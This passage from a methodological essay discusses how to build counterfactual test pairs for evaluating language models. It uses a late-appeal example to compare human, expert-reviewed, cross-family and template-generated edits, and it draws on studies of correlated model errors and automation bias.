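Consistency is still low in models much newer than the ones in that study. *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning* (2026) tested 28 models on linked cases in which a patient's details determine whether a safety rule applies. On average, the models solved 20.0% of the linked pairs, and the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved 48.3%. They were better at applying a rule when it became relevant (57.7%) than at dropping it when it stopped being relevant (37.1%). Editors should therefore write changes in both directions, because a model might learn to accept an appeal when the notice goes astray but fail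 to reject it when the notice arrives.

### Are human edits better than a model's?

*People Make Better Edits* (Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues, 2023) compared human and model edits as training data for classifiers that detect sexist or hateful posts. Each edit was meant to change a post just enough to reverse its label. People had written one set of edits, and three language models (ChatGPT, Flan-T5 and an older system called Polyjuice) wrote the others. The researchers trained classifiers on equal amounts of data and tested them on posts from other sources.

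The classifier trained on human edits did best on hate speech, while one trained on a mixture of human and model edits did best on sexism. ChatGPT's edits ranked just behind the human ones, and the other two models' edits were clearly worse.

The main fault in the model edits was that many didn't reverse the label. Polyjuice, for example, changed "I do not like female engineering teachers" to "I do not like female managers teachers", which is no less sexist. The researchers deliberately assumed that every model edit had worked, so this one went into the training data as "not sexist". In a test, the same mistake would produce a counterfactual pair with the wrong expected result.

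The comparison somewhat favored human edits, because earlier researchers had already removed the invalid ones and nobody had checked the models' edits. Human edits were the best choice only for the hate speech, which expert annotators had edited, and not for the sexist posts, which crowd workers had edited. Expertise may explain the difference, but two datasets are too few to establish that.

The study is also about training older classifiers, and a good training example isn't necessarily a good test item. Gill and colleagues more recently compared human-written and generated test pairs. Besides the negation questions described earlier, they had GPT-4-Turbo recreate part of DROP, the dataset of arithmetic questions in the table above. Each question had an edited version that added a step of reasoning. GPT-4-Turbo answered both questions correctly in 28% of the human-written pairs and 56%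 of the generated ones. All five models did better on the generated pairs, though for Llama the difference was only two points.

The human edits were harder than the generated ones, but they weren't more likely to be valid. When language researchers judged the negation edits without knowing who had written them, they considered 61% of one type of human edit valid, compared with 65% of the generated ones. Gill and colleagues think human editors interpret their instructions more loosely and add their own touches. That probably makes a test more demanding, but it is also a reason to have a second group check the edits.

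GPT-4-Turbo is also an old model, and a current one would probably write better edits. But the case for expert pairs depends on the experts' choice of fact and their decisions, not on better writing. A model that writes better can't replace those judgments if it uses the wrong rule for what is relevant.

### A model drafts and experts decide

Writing is the part that experts can most safely give up, so having a model draft the edits and experts judge them saves expert time. *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025) used roughly this method to test automatic peer reviewers. A language model made some edits meant to damage a paper's argument and others meant to leave it intact, at two to three minutes each. Human annotators found that 90.2% of the edits meant to damage the argument did so, and that 79.4% were as small as they should be.

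However, the annotators saw the edits highlighted, which makes it easier to agree that an edit did what it was meant to. The checks on the harmless edits were also light. One author read ten of each type and found no problems, but that result is compatible with a failure rate of up to about a quarter for each type.

Work in medicine comes closer to the protocol. In *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) had language models alter patient cases by changing the patient's gender, the tone of the message or the format. Three people read each of the 800 resulting texts and decided whether the patient could manage at home, needed a visit, or needed a test or referral. Nobody read two versions of the same case. The readers were 36 medical students, though the paper calls them clinicians.

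In a larger study, *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recruited ten physicians with an average of 12 years' experience. GPT-4o wrote the edits, which again changed gender or tone. Because such an edit might accidentally change something clinical, the researchers limited one analysis to cases in which the physicians' majority decision was the same before and after the edit. The table shows how much accuracy changed on those cases, averaged over the three decisions and four kinds of edit. An answer counts as correct if it matches the physicians' majority decision on the original.

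| | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Physicians | +0.8 |
| MedGemma 27B | −1.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −3.5 |
| GPT-4o | −3.6 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | −13.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | −14.2 |

In one case, a patient with stomach pain blamed a spicy lunch. After a rewrite made the patient sound less certain, all five models recommended a test or referral that they had not recommended for the original. For both versions, most of the physicians saw no need for one.

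The physicians' figure in the table is weak evidence that their decisions are steady, because the researchers selected these cases for that steadiness. The models' losses are more informative, but they don't prove that the edits were harmless. As the paper acknowledges, two texts can get the same yes-or-no decision without being clinically equivalent. In another case, an edit changed "difficulty swallowing" to "some difficulty swallowing", and four models stopped recommending a visit. The physicians still recommended one, but the edited version does sound milder.

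The number of readings also seems to conflict with the paper's statement that no physician saw two versions of a case. The forum posts had about five versions each, with three readings per version, which makes about 15 readings per post from only ten physicians. Some physicians must have read the same post more than once, and any who remembered their first answer would have seemed more consistent than they were.

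### Steadier than experts, or steadier than a paraphrase

*Compared to What?* reanalyzed MedPerturb and found that only five of 120 effects clearly exceeded those of a matched paraphrase. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the results above, because the reanalysis tests whether a particular edit, such as a change of gender, affects a model more than a rewording of about the same size, while *Sense and Sensitivity* measures whether a model changes its decision when physicians don't.

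A model whose answers change after any rewording will score badly on the first measure and show no effect on the second. DeepSeek-R1 may be such a model. Across all the cases, it lost more than 12 points under every kind of edit, whether to gender or tone. That looks more like general instability than a reaction to gender, though only a matched paraphrase could confirm it. The studies also tested different models. The reanalysis used two Llama models, while the largest losses in *Sense and Sensitivity* came from DeepSeek and Qwen.

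The first measure shows the housing office whether a model is reliable enough to use, and the second helps the office find out what is wrong with it. If the hospital stay changes the model's decision but not the officials', the model has made a mistake, and the paraphrase shows whether the excuse or merely the new wording caused it.

Keeping only the cases where experts' judgments did not change is a good way to clean up surface pairs, but would be a poor way to build the whole test. If the generator had called the Dock Street pair a surface pair, this filter would remove it, as would a judge that can only delete pairs. Under the protocol, the pair stays in the test with the officials' label.

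### Cost and disagreement

The MedPerturb readers earned $60 an hour and took about five minutes per text, so each reading cost about $5. With three readers for each of the two versions, a pair costs about $30, excluding the cost of writing it. Experienced specialists would cost more, but a short appeal letter would take less time to read than a patient's history.

Disagreement among readers is a harder problem than cost. The MedPerturb readers had a Fleiss' kappa of only 0.2 to 0.4, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Physicians also disagreed in *Sense and Sensitivity*, where an individual physician matched the majority 85.4% of the time on whether a patient could manage at home. With three readers per case, that means about 44% of these decisions were split two to one.

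When votes are this close, a majority can change by chance. Suppose each physician has an 80% chance of recommending a visit, whatever the wording. A majority of three will then recommend it 89.6% of the time, and two separate groups of three will reach different majorities in about 19% of cases. The filter in *Sense and Sensitivity* removed 9% to 27% of cases, depending on the edit and the decision, probably including some where the edit changed nothing that mattered to the decision.

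Experts also disagree about which facts are relevant. In *OmitEHR* (2026), two clinicians reviewed 250 facts that a system had flagged as missing from summaries of hospital stays. At least one of them thought the omission mattered in 141 cases, but both did in only 71. If one of these clinicians had written a test alone, it would have included many facts that the other considered unimportant. The published results should therefore include the votes, because a model that agrees with one reader in three on a disputed pair has made a smaller mistake, if any, than a model that contradicts all three.

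Expert edits can also contain artifacts. One person wrote all 150 parsing edits for the contrast sets, and a group working from a short list of strategies, such as changing "at least one" to "exactly one", will repeat itself. The tester should therefore run expert pairs through the classifier check from the previous section. Gardner and colleagues advised against training on contrast sets, since a model could learn the editors' habits instead of the task.

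### What experts miss when they review a draft

Asking experts to approve finished pairs is even cheaper, but it brings the generator's rule back into the test. Reviewers can make both kinds of error that *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes in people who rely on automated advice. They may follow wrong advice despite evidence against it (a commission error), or fail to act because the system didn't prompt them to (an omission error).

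Commission errors can be common even among specialists. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones.

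The most relevant evidence comes from *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), in which 410 crowd workers labelled texts on subjective questions. Those who saw a model's suggestions moved towards its labels and felt more confident, but they worked no faster. Scoring the model against these labels raised its F1 by as much as 0.56 on some categories. So people who review a model's suggestions can still let its mistakes into a test. Experts may resist the model's influence better than crowd workers, though the radiologists' results are not encouraging.

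Drafts don't always do harm. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a real-world trial in which physicians' notes showed no detectable change when a chatbot assisted the consultation. But those physicians had the patient in front of them, and someone reviewing a drafted pair may have only the draft.

In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) found both benefits and risks in editing AI drafts. Nine eye surgeons answered 144 patients' questions about cataract surgery, sometimes from scratch and sometimes by editing a draft from GPT-4o. Other surgeons in the group, who didn't know which was which, rated the edited drafts as more accurate, more complete and less harmful. One surgeon said they worried about forgetting something when writing from scratch.

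But the surgeons changed only 34 of the 144 drafts they could edit directly. One surgeon kept the advice to wait a week before washing the hair because it was "not completely wrong", though he would have said two weeks. The time saved came from leaving drafts unchanged. Writing an answer from scratch took 52 seconds. Answering with a draft took 28 seconds on average, but 50 seconds when the surgeon changed the draft.

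A good test has different requirements from a good answer to a patient. A patient still gets reasonable advice if a surgeon accepts one week instead of two. But when an official accepts a label that is "not completely wrong", the test rewards agreement with the generator on exactly the kind of borderline fact it was meant to examine.

Omissions are harder to guard against. The surgeons made 39 deletions and 27 substitutions but only 14 additions. If the generator writes no pairs about the address, an official can correctly approve every pair and the test will still not cover the address.

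A judge model is unlikely to fill this gap. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), the best of eight judges flagged 51.3% of clinical texts that contained a wrong statement and 10% of correct ones. When the error was an omission, it flagged 8.3% of the texts with errors and 6.5% of the correct ones. *OmitEHR*, which was built to detect omissions, found an average of 2.84 per summary that both clinicians considered important, compared with 0.68 for a judge based on GPT-5-mini.

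If the experts listed the decisive facts before seeing the drafts, the tester can check a set of test pairs much more simply, by counting the pairs that vary each fact. If none vary the address, for example, the editors write some that do.

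## Pairs written by a different model family

A language model from another family can write test pairs far more cheaply than experts. If a Claude model wrote the training cases, for example, a Gemini model could choose the facts, write the edits and set the expected results.

There is a good case for having a different model family write the pairs. The new writer is unlikely to share the generator's favorite phrases, which gave models an advantage on their own texts in the translation study by Xu and colleagues, and it won't repeat one-off errors in the generator's labels. Yuan and colleagues greatly reduced self-bias by pooling several generators. Some artifacts appear in model-written text regardless of developer, but the classifier check can find many of them. Most importantly, if the generator treats the address on the notice as a clerical detail and the new writer doesn't, a copy of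 the generator will fail the new pairs about the address.

Using a different model family to write the pairs removes the peculiarities of one generator, but not the mistakes that both families make. There is some reason to expect shared mistakes about late appeals, because many offices and courts excuse people who missed a deadline because they were in hospital. Models trained on similar text could easily all write pairs as if this office did too.

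### Counting what the new pairs expose

Suppose the appeal files contain 100 facts. The generator misjudges the relevance of 10, the second family also misjudges 10, and they make 6 of the same mistakes. The second family writes one pair for each fact, and the tester tests a model that has copied the generator's rule on these pairs.

| Who misjudges the fact | Number of facts | The copy's result |
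|---|---|---|
| Neither family | 86 | Passes, and is right |
| Both families | 6 | Passes, but is wrong |
| Only the generator | 4 | Fails, and is wrong |
| Only the second family | 4 | Fails, but is right |

The new pairs expose 4 of the generator's 10 errors and raise 4 false alarms. The copy scores 92%, although it is right about only 90 of the facts. A model that followed the experts' rule would score 90%, because it would fail on the 10 facts that the second family misjudges. A developer who chose the model with the higher score would still keep the copy.

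More generally, if each family misjudges e facts and they share s of these mistakes, the copy fails 2(e − s) pairs and the model with the experts' rule fails e. The copy fails fewer pairs when the families share more than half of their mistakes.

The test would be much better if the two families' errors were independent. The second family would be expected to misjudge only 1 of the 10 facts that the generator gets wrong. Its pairs would expose the other 9 errors and raise 9 false alarms, and the copy would score 82%, clearly below the better model's 90%.

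The score does not identify which failures are real in either case, so experts have to judge the disagreements. This is a good use of their time because, with six shared mistakes, they would find 4 errors in 8 facts, while 8 facts picked at random would contain fewer than one on average.

Agreement between the families is much less informative. Of the 92 facts on which they agree, both are wrong on 6, or 6.5%. The generator alone was wrong on 10%, so adding a second family lowers the error rate only slightly. If the errors were independent, only about 1 in 82 agreements would be wrong, so the value of using a second family depends on how many errors the two share.

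### Do judges from another family match people better?

*Truth or Twist?* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) studied the models that judge edited texts rather than those that write them, but a pair's expected result depends on the judge's decision about whether the label changed. Five models from the Qwen and Llama families edited texts to change the correct label. Fifteen judge models then labelled the edited texts, and the researchers calculated the share of edits that had worked according to each judge. They compared these rates with the answers of 90 native English speakers recruited online.

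The study distinguishes four relations between generator and judge:

- they are the same model;
- they belong to the same family;
- they are independent, in which case the judge may or may not have had extra training (fine-tuning) on the dataset in question;
- the judge is a distilled model, which here means one with the generator's architecture that has learned from the output of a stronger model in a third family.

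For each relation, Wang and colleagues divided the number of times a judge came closest to people by the number of times it came furthest from them. Independent judges without fine-tuning had the best ratio, at 2.17, followed by distilled judges at 0.83 and independent, fine-tuned judges at 0.54. The fine-tuned judges did poorly even though they were mostly among the best at labelling the original texts.

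Even the best judge differed from people by about 23 percentage points on average. Averaging the published gaps over all 30 combinations of generator, editing method and dataset also makes the advantage of independence look smaller.

| Judge | Relation to the generator | Average gap from people (points) |
|---|---|---|
| The generator itself | Same model | 28 |
| Phi-4 | Independent, not fine-tuned | 26 |
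| Mistral Large | Independent, not fine-tuned | 31 |
| BERT | Independent, fine-tuned | 32 |
| RoBERTa | Independent, fine-tuned | 34 |

On this measure, one independent judge did slightly better than the generator judging its own work, and the other did slightly worse. The fine-tuned judges still score lowest. One plausible reason is that fine-tuning taught them the dataset's artifacts, which stop being reliable once the text is edited.

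However, the human answers are not a very reliable standard. In one of the three tasks, which was to say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, people said that every edit by every generator had changed the label. Wang and colleagues suspect that inserted keywords influenced their answers. The study also compares overall rates, so a judge could match people's rate while disagreeing with them about individual texts.

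The other two tasks were identifying the topic of a news story and the sentiment of a film review. None of the three tasks requires expertise. If judges from another model family can't reliably tell whether an edited story is still about sport, there is little reason to expect them to do better at deciding whether a misdirected notice starts a deadline.

### Different developers, same wrong answers

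Several studies have directly measured how similar models' mistakes are. The largest, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. It measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both got a question wrong.

On one leaderboard, with 71 models, this happened 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if the models had picked among the wrong options at random. On the other, with 349 models, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13%. (Most of its questions had ten options.)

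Models from the same company agreed on their errors more often, but on the smaller leaderboard this added only about 2 percentage points. Accuracy had a much larger effect, since agreement on wrong answers was more than 13 points higher when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. This is a problem for testers, who will want a strong model to write the pairs.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, a task closer to expert judgment. They subtracted the human ratings from each model's ratings to get its errors. For models of average accuracy from different companies, the errors had a correlation of about 0.65. Coming from the same company made no clear difference. The figure is probably somewhat too high, because an unusual human rating makes every model look wrong in the same direction.

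Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, found the same pattern between GPT-4.1 and three Claude models on 46 graduate-level science questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both failed 15 of the questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of those, about twice as many as expected by chance. The result for Claude Sonnet 4.6 was similar, but the match with Claude Opus 4.7, on 6 of 12 shared failures, could have been chance. With so few questions, this is supporting evidence at best.

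*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions that legal experts had checked. When models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Models with similar scores also tended to give similar answers, regardless of which company had made the models. For example, Claude Opus 4.5's answers were more similar to Gemini 3.1 Pro's than to Claude Sonnet 4.5's.

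Adding more families and taking a vote didn't help. The majority answer of all 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote couldn't identify which one.

### Why these figures don't carry over to relevance

The calculation with 100 facts requires how often the two families fail on the same fact. The 87% describes which option models choose once they have failed, so it does not imply that the two families would share nearly nine of their ten mistakes.

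Models can differ a lot in which questions they get wrong. In the Colombian study, some of the 15 models were right and others wrong on about two thirds of the 305 questions. All 15 failed on only 5 questions, and at least some of those were unfair, for example because they asked about a document the models hadn't seen.

With a yes-or-no question, the choice of wrong option disappears. If two models are both wrong about whether the hospital stay matters, they have necessarily given the same wrong answer. So every fact that both families misjudge produces a pair that the copy passes, and the only thing left to measure is how often they misjudge the same fact. (Two models can still agree that a fact matters and disagree about the direction.)

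The most useful figures therefore come from choices between two options. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had judge models pick the better of two answers. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91% to 93% of 400 RewardBench pairs, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56.

The calculation with 100 facts turns out to assume almost exactly this. If each family is wrong 10% of the time and both are wrong 6% of the time, the correlation is

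(0.06 − 0.10 × 0.10) / (0.10 × 0.90) ≈ 0.56

An estimate of six shared errors out of ten is therefore not pessimistic. On a second dataset, which covers safety, the same three models were right only 71% of the time and the correlation was 0.60. Two models with those figures would share about seven in ten of their errors.

Hossain and colleagues convert such correlations into an effective number of judges. For n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, this number is n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]. With three judges and a correlation of 0.56, it is 1.4, so a panel of models from three companies supplied little more independent evidence than one model.

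Some of this overlap may come from wrong labels in the answer key. If a label is wrong, every accurate model will seem to make the same mistake, and for models that are right 92% of the time, a few wrong labels could account for a good share of the errors. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly reversing up to 10% of the labels barely changed the correlation, but their result is for a group of much weaker judges.

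Evidence is mixed on whether changing family helps. In the RewardBench test, leading models from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 for three Gemini models. *Hidden Clones* (2026) found a modest benefit among 17 models that answer questions about images, with a correlation of 0.67 within families and 0.53 across them. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found no clear difference between within-family and cross-family correlations when small models made numerical estimates.

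A weaker model would be more independent. The correlation between the leading judges and small open-weight ones, whose parameters anyone can download, was only 0.07. But the small judges were right 66% of the time. At that accuracy, the second family would misjudge 34 of the 100 facts. With a correlation of 0.07, its pairs would expose five or six of the generator's ten errors and raise about 30 false alarms. The experts would have to settle about 35 disagreements to find one or two more errors than a strong model's pairs would expose.

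### When models agree with each other but not with experts

Medical ethics allows a more direct comparison because several studies have asked models and physicians the same questions. In *Disagreements in Medical Ethics Question Answering Between Large Language Models and Physicians* (2024), Soffer, Nesselroth and colleagues had GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B write 1,248 multiple-choice questions and answer them all. Twelve physicians answered a sample.

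The models agreed with each other 76.8% of the time, while the physicians agreed with each other 55.9% of the time and with the models 57.9%. Soffer and colleagues suggest that such consistency could make models useful as consultants. But models that shared a mistaken rule would agree just as often. And because the physicians disagreed so often, many of the questions may have had no single right answer.

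A later study avoids that difficulty because its physicians mostly agreed. Mugu, Carr and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics*, put 44 yes-or-no cases about patients' rights to five physicians and three models. Kappa was 0.77 among the physicians and 0.73 among the models. But the models' agreement with the physicians' majority was only 0.32 for GPT-4o, 0.14 for Llama 3.1 and 0 for Gemini 1.5, which matched the majority on 22 of the 44 cases.

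In one case, a teacher brings a nine-year-old girl to hospital with a broken elbow that needs surgery, but not urgently. Gemini's answer was that the surgeon could operate, which overlooked the need for a parent's consent. If any one of these models had written a test, the other two would probably have scored well on it, and the agreement between model families would have looked like confirmation.

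Better prompts raised all three models to 38 to 40 matches out of 44. The researchers kept adjusting the prompts on the same cases, so the gain on new ones may be smaller. Still, the gain suggests that some shared mistakes are easy to remove. The housing office should give the second model family its written rules, including the rule that no excuse extends the deadline.

These models are old, but newer ones also agree fairly often. Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues (2026), in *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models*, gave 60 short yes-or-no dilemmas to five models from different developers, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Pairs of models gave the same answer 79% of the time (kappa 0.55). One model disagreed with the other four in 19 cases, and in 13 of those it was Llama 3 8B, by far the smallest. No physicians answered the dilemmas, so the study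 can't show whether the majority was right.

The best evidence that families differ comes from *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026). The study gave 12 models 50 dilemmas in which each option favours some values over others, such as a patient's wishes over safety, and inferred from their choices how much weight each model gave to four values. The models' priorities varied considerably, and most fell within the range found among 25 physicians.

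A second family may well weigh a fact differently from the generator. But the researchers chose dilemmas on which reasonable physicians can disagree, and in 24 of the 50, neither option won more than 70% of the physicians' votes. A difference between families on such a case is more useful as a sign that the pair may need the "agnostic" label than as evidence of an error.

Model-written cases can need a lot of expert correction. In the same project, a language model drafted the dilemmas, and physicians rejected 60 of the 110 they reviewed. They also changed the labels for which values each option promoted or violated in 36% of the 50 dilemmas they kept. Those labels serve a similar purpose to a relevance rule.

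### Choosing the family

The fact that two models come from different companies is weak evidence that they follow different rules. On one of the leaderboards that Kim and colleagues studied, a Google model and a model from the company Writer chose the same option on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two.

The tester should first check which models the pair-writing model was built from or trained on. NVIDIA's Nemotron model in the Colombian study is a version of Meta's Llama. The distilled judges in *Truth or Twist?* were Qwen and Llama models trained on output from DeepSeek-R1, so each is related to two families. The model under test needs the same check. If it is a Llama model that learned from cases written by Claude, neither a Llama nor a Claude model counts as a different family.

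Developers rarely publish their full training data, but they often name the datasets used for fine-tuning. Two models from unrelated companies may both have learned from UltraFeedback, and so from the same model-generated scores. The tester must also avoid linking the two models by fine-tuning the second on the generator's cases or showing it a few of them as examples. Either would improve the second model's grasp of the task by teaching it the generator's rule.

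When nothing useful is known about a model's training, its output offers some clues. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared 38 models by compressing their answers to open-ended prompts. Two texts share many patterns if compressing them together takes little more space than compressing one alone. After adjusting for how often each character occurred, Tieman and Markou checked whether this similarity predicted shared wrong answers on ten separate benchmarks.

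Shared failure was modestly lower between less similar models. On a scale where 0 is chance, it averaged 0.167 for the most similar pairs of models and 0.086 for the least similar. The method needs no labelled cases, so it could help a tester draw up a shortlist. But even the least similar models failed together more often than chance, and the measure of shared failure combines being wrong on the same question with choosing the same wrong answer.

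A better, more direct check is to ask each candidate family about the facts the experts already ruled on while looking for disagreements with the generator. The most important result is how many of the generator's known mistakes a candidate repeats, followed by how many new ones it makes. Small samples leave these results very uncertain. If a candidate repeats 6 of 10 known mistakes, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter to nearly nine tenths.

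## Pairs made from templates and structured records

A tester can also make pairs without a language model. People write a schema that lists the facts a case can contain, the values each fact can take and the rule that turns those values into a decision. A short program fills in a template, changes one value and applies the rule to both versions to determine whether the decision should change.

The program doesn't soften the tone or correct a typo when it changes an address, so it avoids most off-target changes. The relevance rule is also written down, whereas with a generator the tester has to infer it from lists and labels.

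### A schema for late appeals

Here is a small schema with four fields and two values for each.

| Field | Values |
|---|---|
| Notice | "14 Mill Lane, to which" or "9 Dock Street, from which" |
| Arrival | 28 March or 12 May |
| Reason | "misread the deadline" or "was in hospital" |
| Time in the town | two years or twenty years |

The rule is to accept the appeal if the notice went to Dock Street or the appeal arrived by 31 March, and otherwise to reject it. The template below has its changeable parts in italics.

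> The office refused Ms Adeyemi's application on 3 March. It posted the notice that day to *14 Mill Lane, to which* she had moved in January after giving the office her new address. Her appeal arrived on *12 May*. She explains that she *misread the deadline*. She has lived in the town for *two years*.

The rule rejects this appeal. The program can now make one pair of each kind from it.

| Change | Decision under the rule | Kind of pair |
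|---|---|---|
| Notice becomes "9 Dock Street, from which" | Accept | Counterfactual |
| Reason becomes "was in hospital" | Reject | Surface |

Both edited versions have as many words as the original, so their length doesn't reveal the kind of pair.

### Facts that matter only in combination

The schema allows 16 cases, which form 32 pairs that differ in exactly one field. In 16 of these pairs, the program changes the notice address or the arrival date, the two fields in the rule, but the decision changes in only 8 of them. The address makes no difference if the appeal arrived on 28 March, because the office would accept it anyway, and the date makes no difference if the notice went to Dock Street.

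A schema that marked these two fields as decisive would therefore mislabel 8 of the 32 pairs. To label them correctly, the program has to apply the rule to each complete case and compare the results. Those 8 are then difficult surface pairs. For example, a model that rejects every late appeal will change its decision when the date changes, even if the deadline never started.

In law, whether a fact matters can depend on many other facts. Zhang, Grabmair and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*, tested models on American trade-secret law, where lawyers argue about whether the differences between a new case and an earlier one are significant. The researchers took their rules from CATO, an older computer model of legal argument. Under these rules, a difference that favors one side is significant if nothing else in the other case supports that side on the same points.

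In one example, a company sues a former employee who knew that its information was confidential. The company had no security measures and had waived its confidentiality agreement. In an earlier case, another company without security measures lost. The employee's knowledge is a significant difference because nothing in the earlier case suggests that the employee there had notice of confidentiality. If another fact in the earlier case suggested such notice, the difference would no longer be significant.

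A program generated 253 test items for each task, with four facts in each case, and a solver worked out the answers from the rules. All six models listed the differences perfectly. But the five reasoning models named exactly the significant ones only 11% to 34% of the time, although the prompt contained the rules. GPT-5 was right about individual differences 92% of the time but about the whole set only 23% of the time. Two such cases can have at most eight differences, so if its errors were independent, it should have got at least about half of the sets right.

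Newer models may do better, and the test covers one area of law and gives the facts as a bare list. Still, the test's findings are a good reason to have a program compute the expected result, even if a model has the same rule in its prompt.

### Whose rule it is

An official can check the rule for late appeals in a minute, which is much easier than checking thousands of labels. But the rule still reflects its author's judgment. If the generator wrote the schema, the rule might accept an appeal if the applicant was in hospital or the appeal arrived by 31 March. The program would apply that rule consistently, and a copy of the generator would again score 100%.

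Officials would probably object to that rule because it plainly contradicts theirs, but they might not notice if the schema had no field for the address. As with drafted pairs, the experts should list the decisive facts before they see a model's version.

People make mistakes in written rules too. In Zhang and colleagues' worked example, the search for other support is in the new case, but the models are instructed to look in the earlier one. Both versions of the rule give the same answer here, and anyone can find the mistake because the paper includes both.

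*HOLogicBench* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,379 reasoning problems that use rules from Chinese criminal law, fictional regulations and a university's 20-clause expenses policy. GPT-5.3 translated the rules into formal logic, the researchers corrected the translation by hand, and Isabelle, a program that checks proofs, confirmed the answers.

The proofs show that the answers follow from the formal rules, but only the check by hand tests whether those rules match the university's policy. GPT-5.3 at least had an existing text to translate, which gave it less influence over what counted as relevant than writing a schema from scratch would have.

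### One field at a time in hospital notes

The method works on a large scale. Zurdo Tagliabue, Oss Boll and colleagues (2025), in *DeVisE*, took 1,001 records of intensive care patients at a Boston hospital and kept only the information available at admission. They then changed the patient's age, gender, ethnicity or one of six vital signs and left the rest of the note unchanged, which produced 166,731 edited notes. Eight models predicted whether each patient would die in hospital and how long they would stay in intensive care.

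Clinical guidelines supplied the bands for the vital signs. A heart rate of 89 is normal, for example, and 120 is very high. If a measurement moves further from normal, the predicted risk of death and length of stay should both rise.

The researchers still used a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, to find the original vital signs in the notes. It got about 5% of them wrong, and the researchers corrected these by hand. Age, gender and ethnicity came from the hospital's structured records, and the researchers found no errors in those replacements. They also used a file-comparison tool to check that each edit changed only the intended value.

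Zurdo Tagliabue and colleagues tested every case both as the full note and as a short template containing only the fields in the schema. The table gives results for changes to vital signs, averaged over the eight models.

| | Full notes | Template |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction of death or survival changes | 4.4% | 21.9% |
| Risk of death moves in the expected direction | 67.1% | 87.9% |
| Predicted band for length of stay changes | 3.4% | 29.0% |
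| Length of stay moves in the expected direction | 65.2% | 81.0% |

Predictions may rightly change less often in a full note, since the rest of the note can outweigh one measurement. The drop in how often they change in the correct direction is more worrying, because it suggests that a test made only from templates can overstate how well a model performs. A model might respond to Dock Street in a five-sentence case but not in a thirty-page file, so I would also have the program make the same changes in some complete files.

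A schema also needs to distinguish "no" from "not mentioned". In *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis* (2026), the edits to a patient's travel history included deleting it, marking it as unspecified and saying that the patient had travelled recently. The study also removed irrelevant skin details from hernia cases, which could move a model from skin and allergy diagnoses back towards hernia. An irrelevant field can therefore do harm by making a competing diagnosis look more likely.

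### Impossible cases

Changing one field can produce an impossible case. Zurdo Tagliabue and colleagues drew values evenly from each band, and their band for a very low heart rate runs from 1 to 40 beats a minute, so the program could give a pulse of 3 to a patient who is sitting up and talking. Changing only the upper blood pressure reading could also push it below the lower one. The researchers acknowledge that their extreme bands can yield rare values, and that they treat very low and very high readings as equally severe although their clinical effects may differ.

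The schema for late appeals has the same fault. In half of its 16 cases, the appeal arrived on 28 March, three days before the deadline, yet Ms Adeyemi explains why it was late. The tester could drop the explanation from those cases, but then changing the date would also delete a sentence. A better fix would be to reword the field to suit both dates. For instance, she could mention a hospital stay in early March. That stay is a weaker excuse for an appeal that arrived in May, so the pair becomes a weaker test of whether sympathy affects the decision.

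A pair can test a single fact even when several values have to change together. To edit heart rate in patient recordings, *Feedback-Robust AI for Patient Knowledge Graphs* (2026) alters the heart trace, the optical pulse signal and the arterial pressure by the same factor, because a patient has only one heart rate. For written cases, *Counterfactual Self-Evolving Agents for Evidence-Grounded Reasoning* (2026) allows several edits if the text repeats the fact being changed or contains a statement that would contradict the new one.

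### Taking the second case from real data

Another way to avoid impossible cases is to find the second case in existing data instead of writing it. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* to study whether a model's explanation of one answer helps others predict its answer to a similar question. They show how single-field edits can go wrong. One edit turned an employee into an executive earning less than $3,000 a month, and another produced a woman in her thirties who had gone through menopause at 40 or later.

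They instead used tables of people such as heart patients and bank customers. They sorted numbers into bands, looked for records that differed from a starting record in at most two fields, and turned the records into sentences with a template. This produced 7,000 pairs, 1,000 from each of seven datasets. Only 5,000 of the pairs come from collected records, because a program generated the moral dilemmas in one dataset and the table of employees is synthetic.

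The main cost comes when several fields differ at once. Suppose an office's archive contains these two appeals:

| Notice went to | Appeal arrived | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|
| Her current address | 12 May | Reject |
| Her old address | 28 March | Accept |

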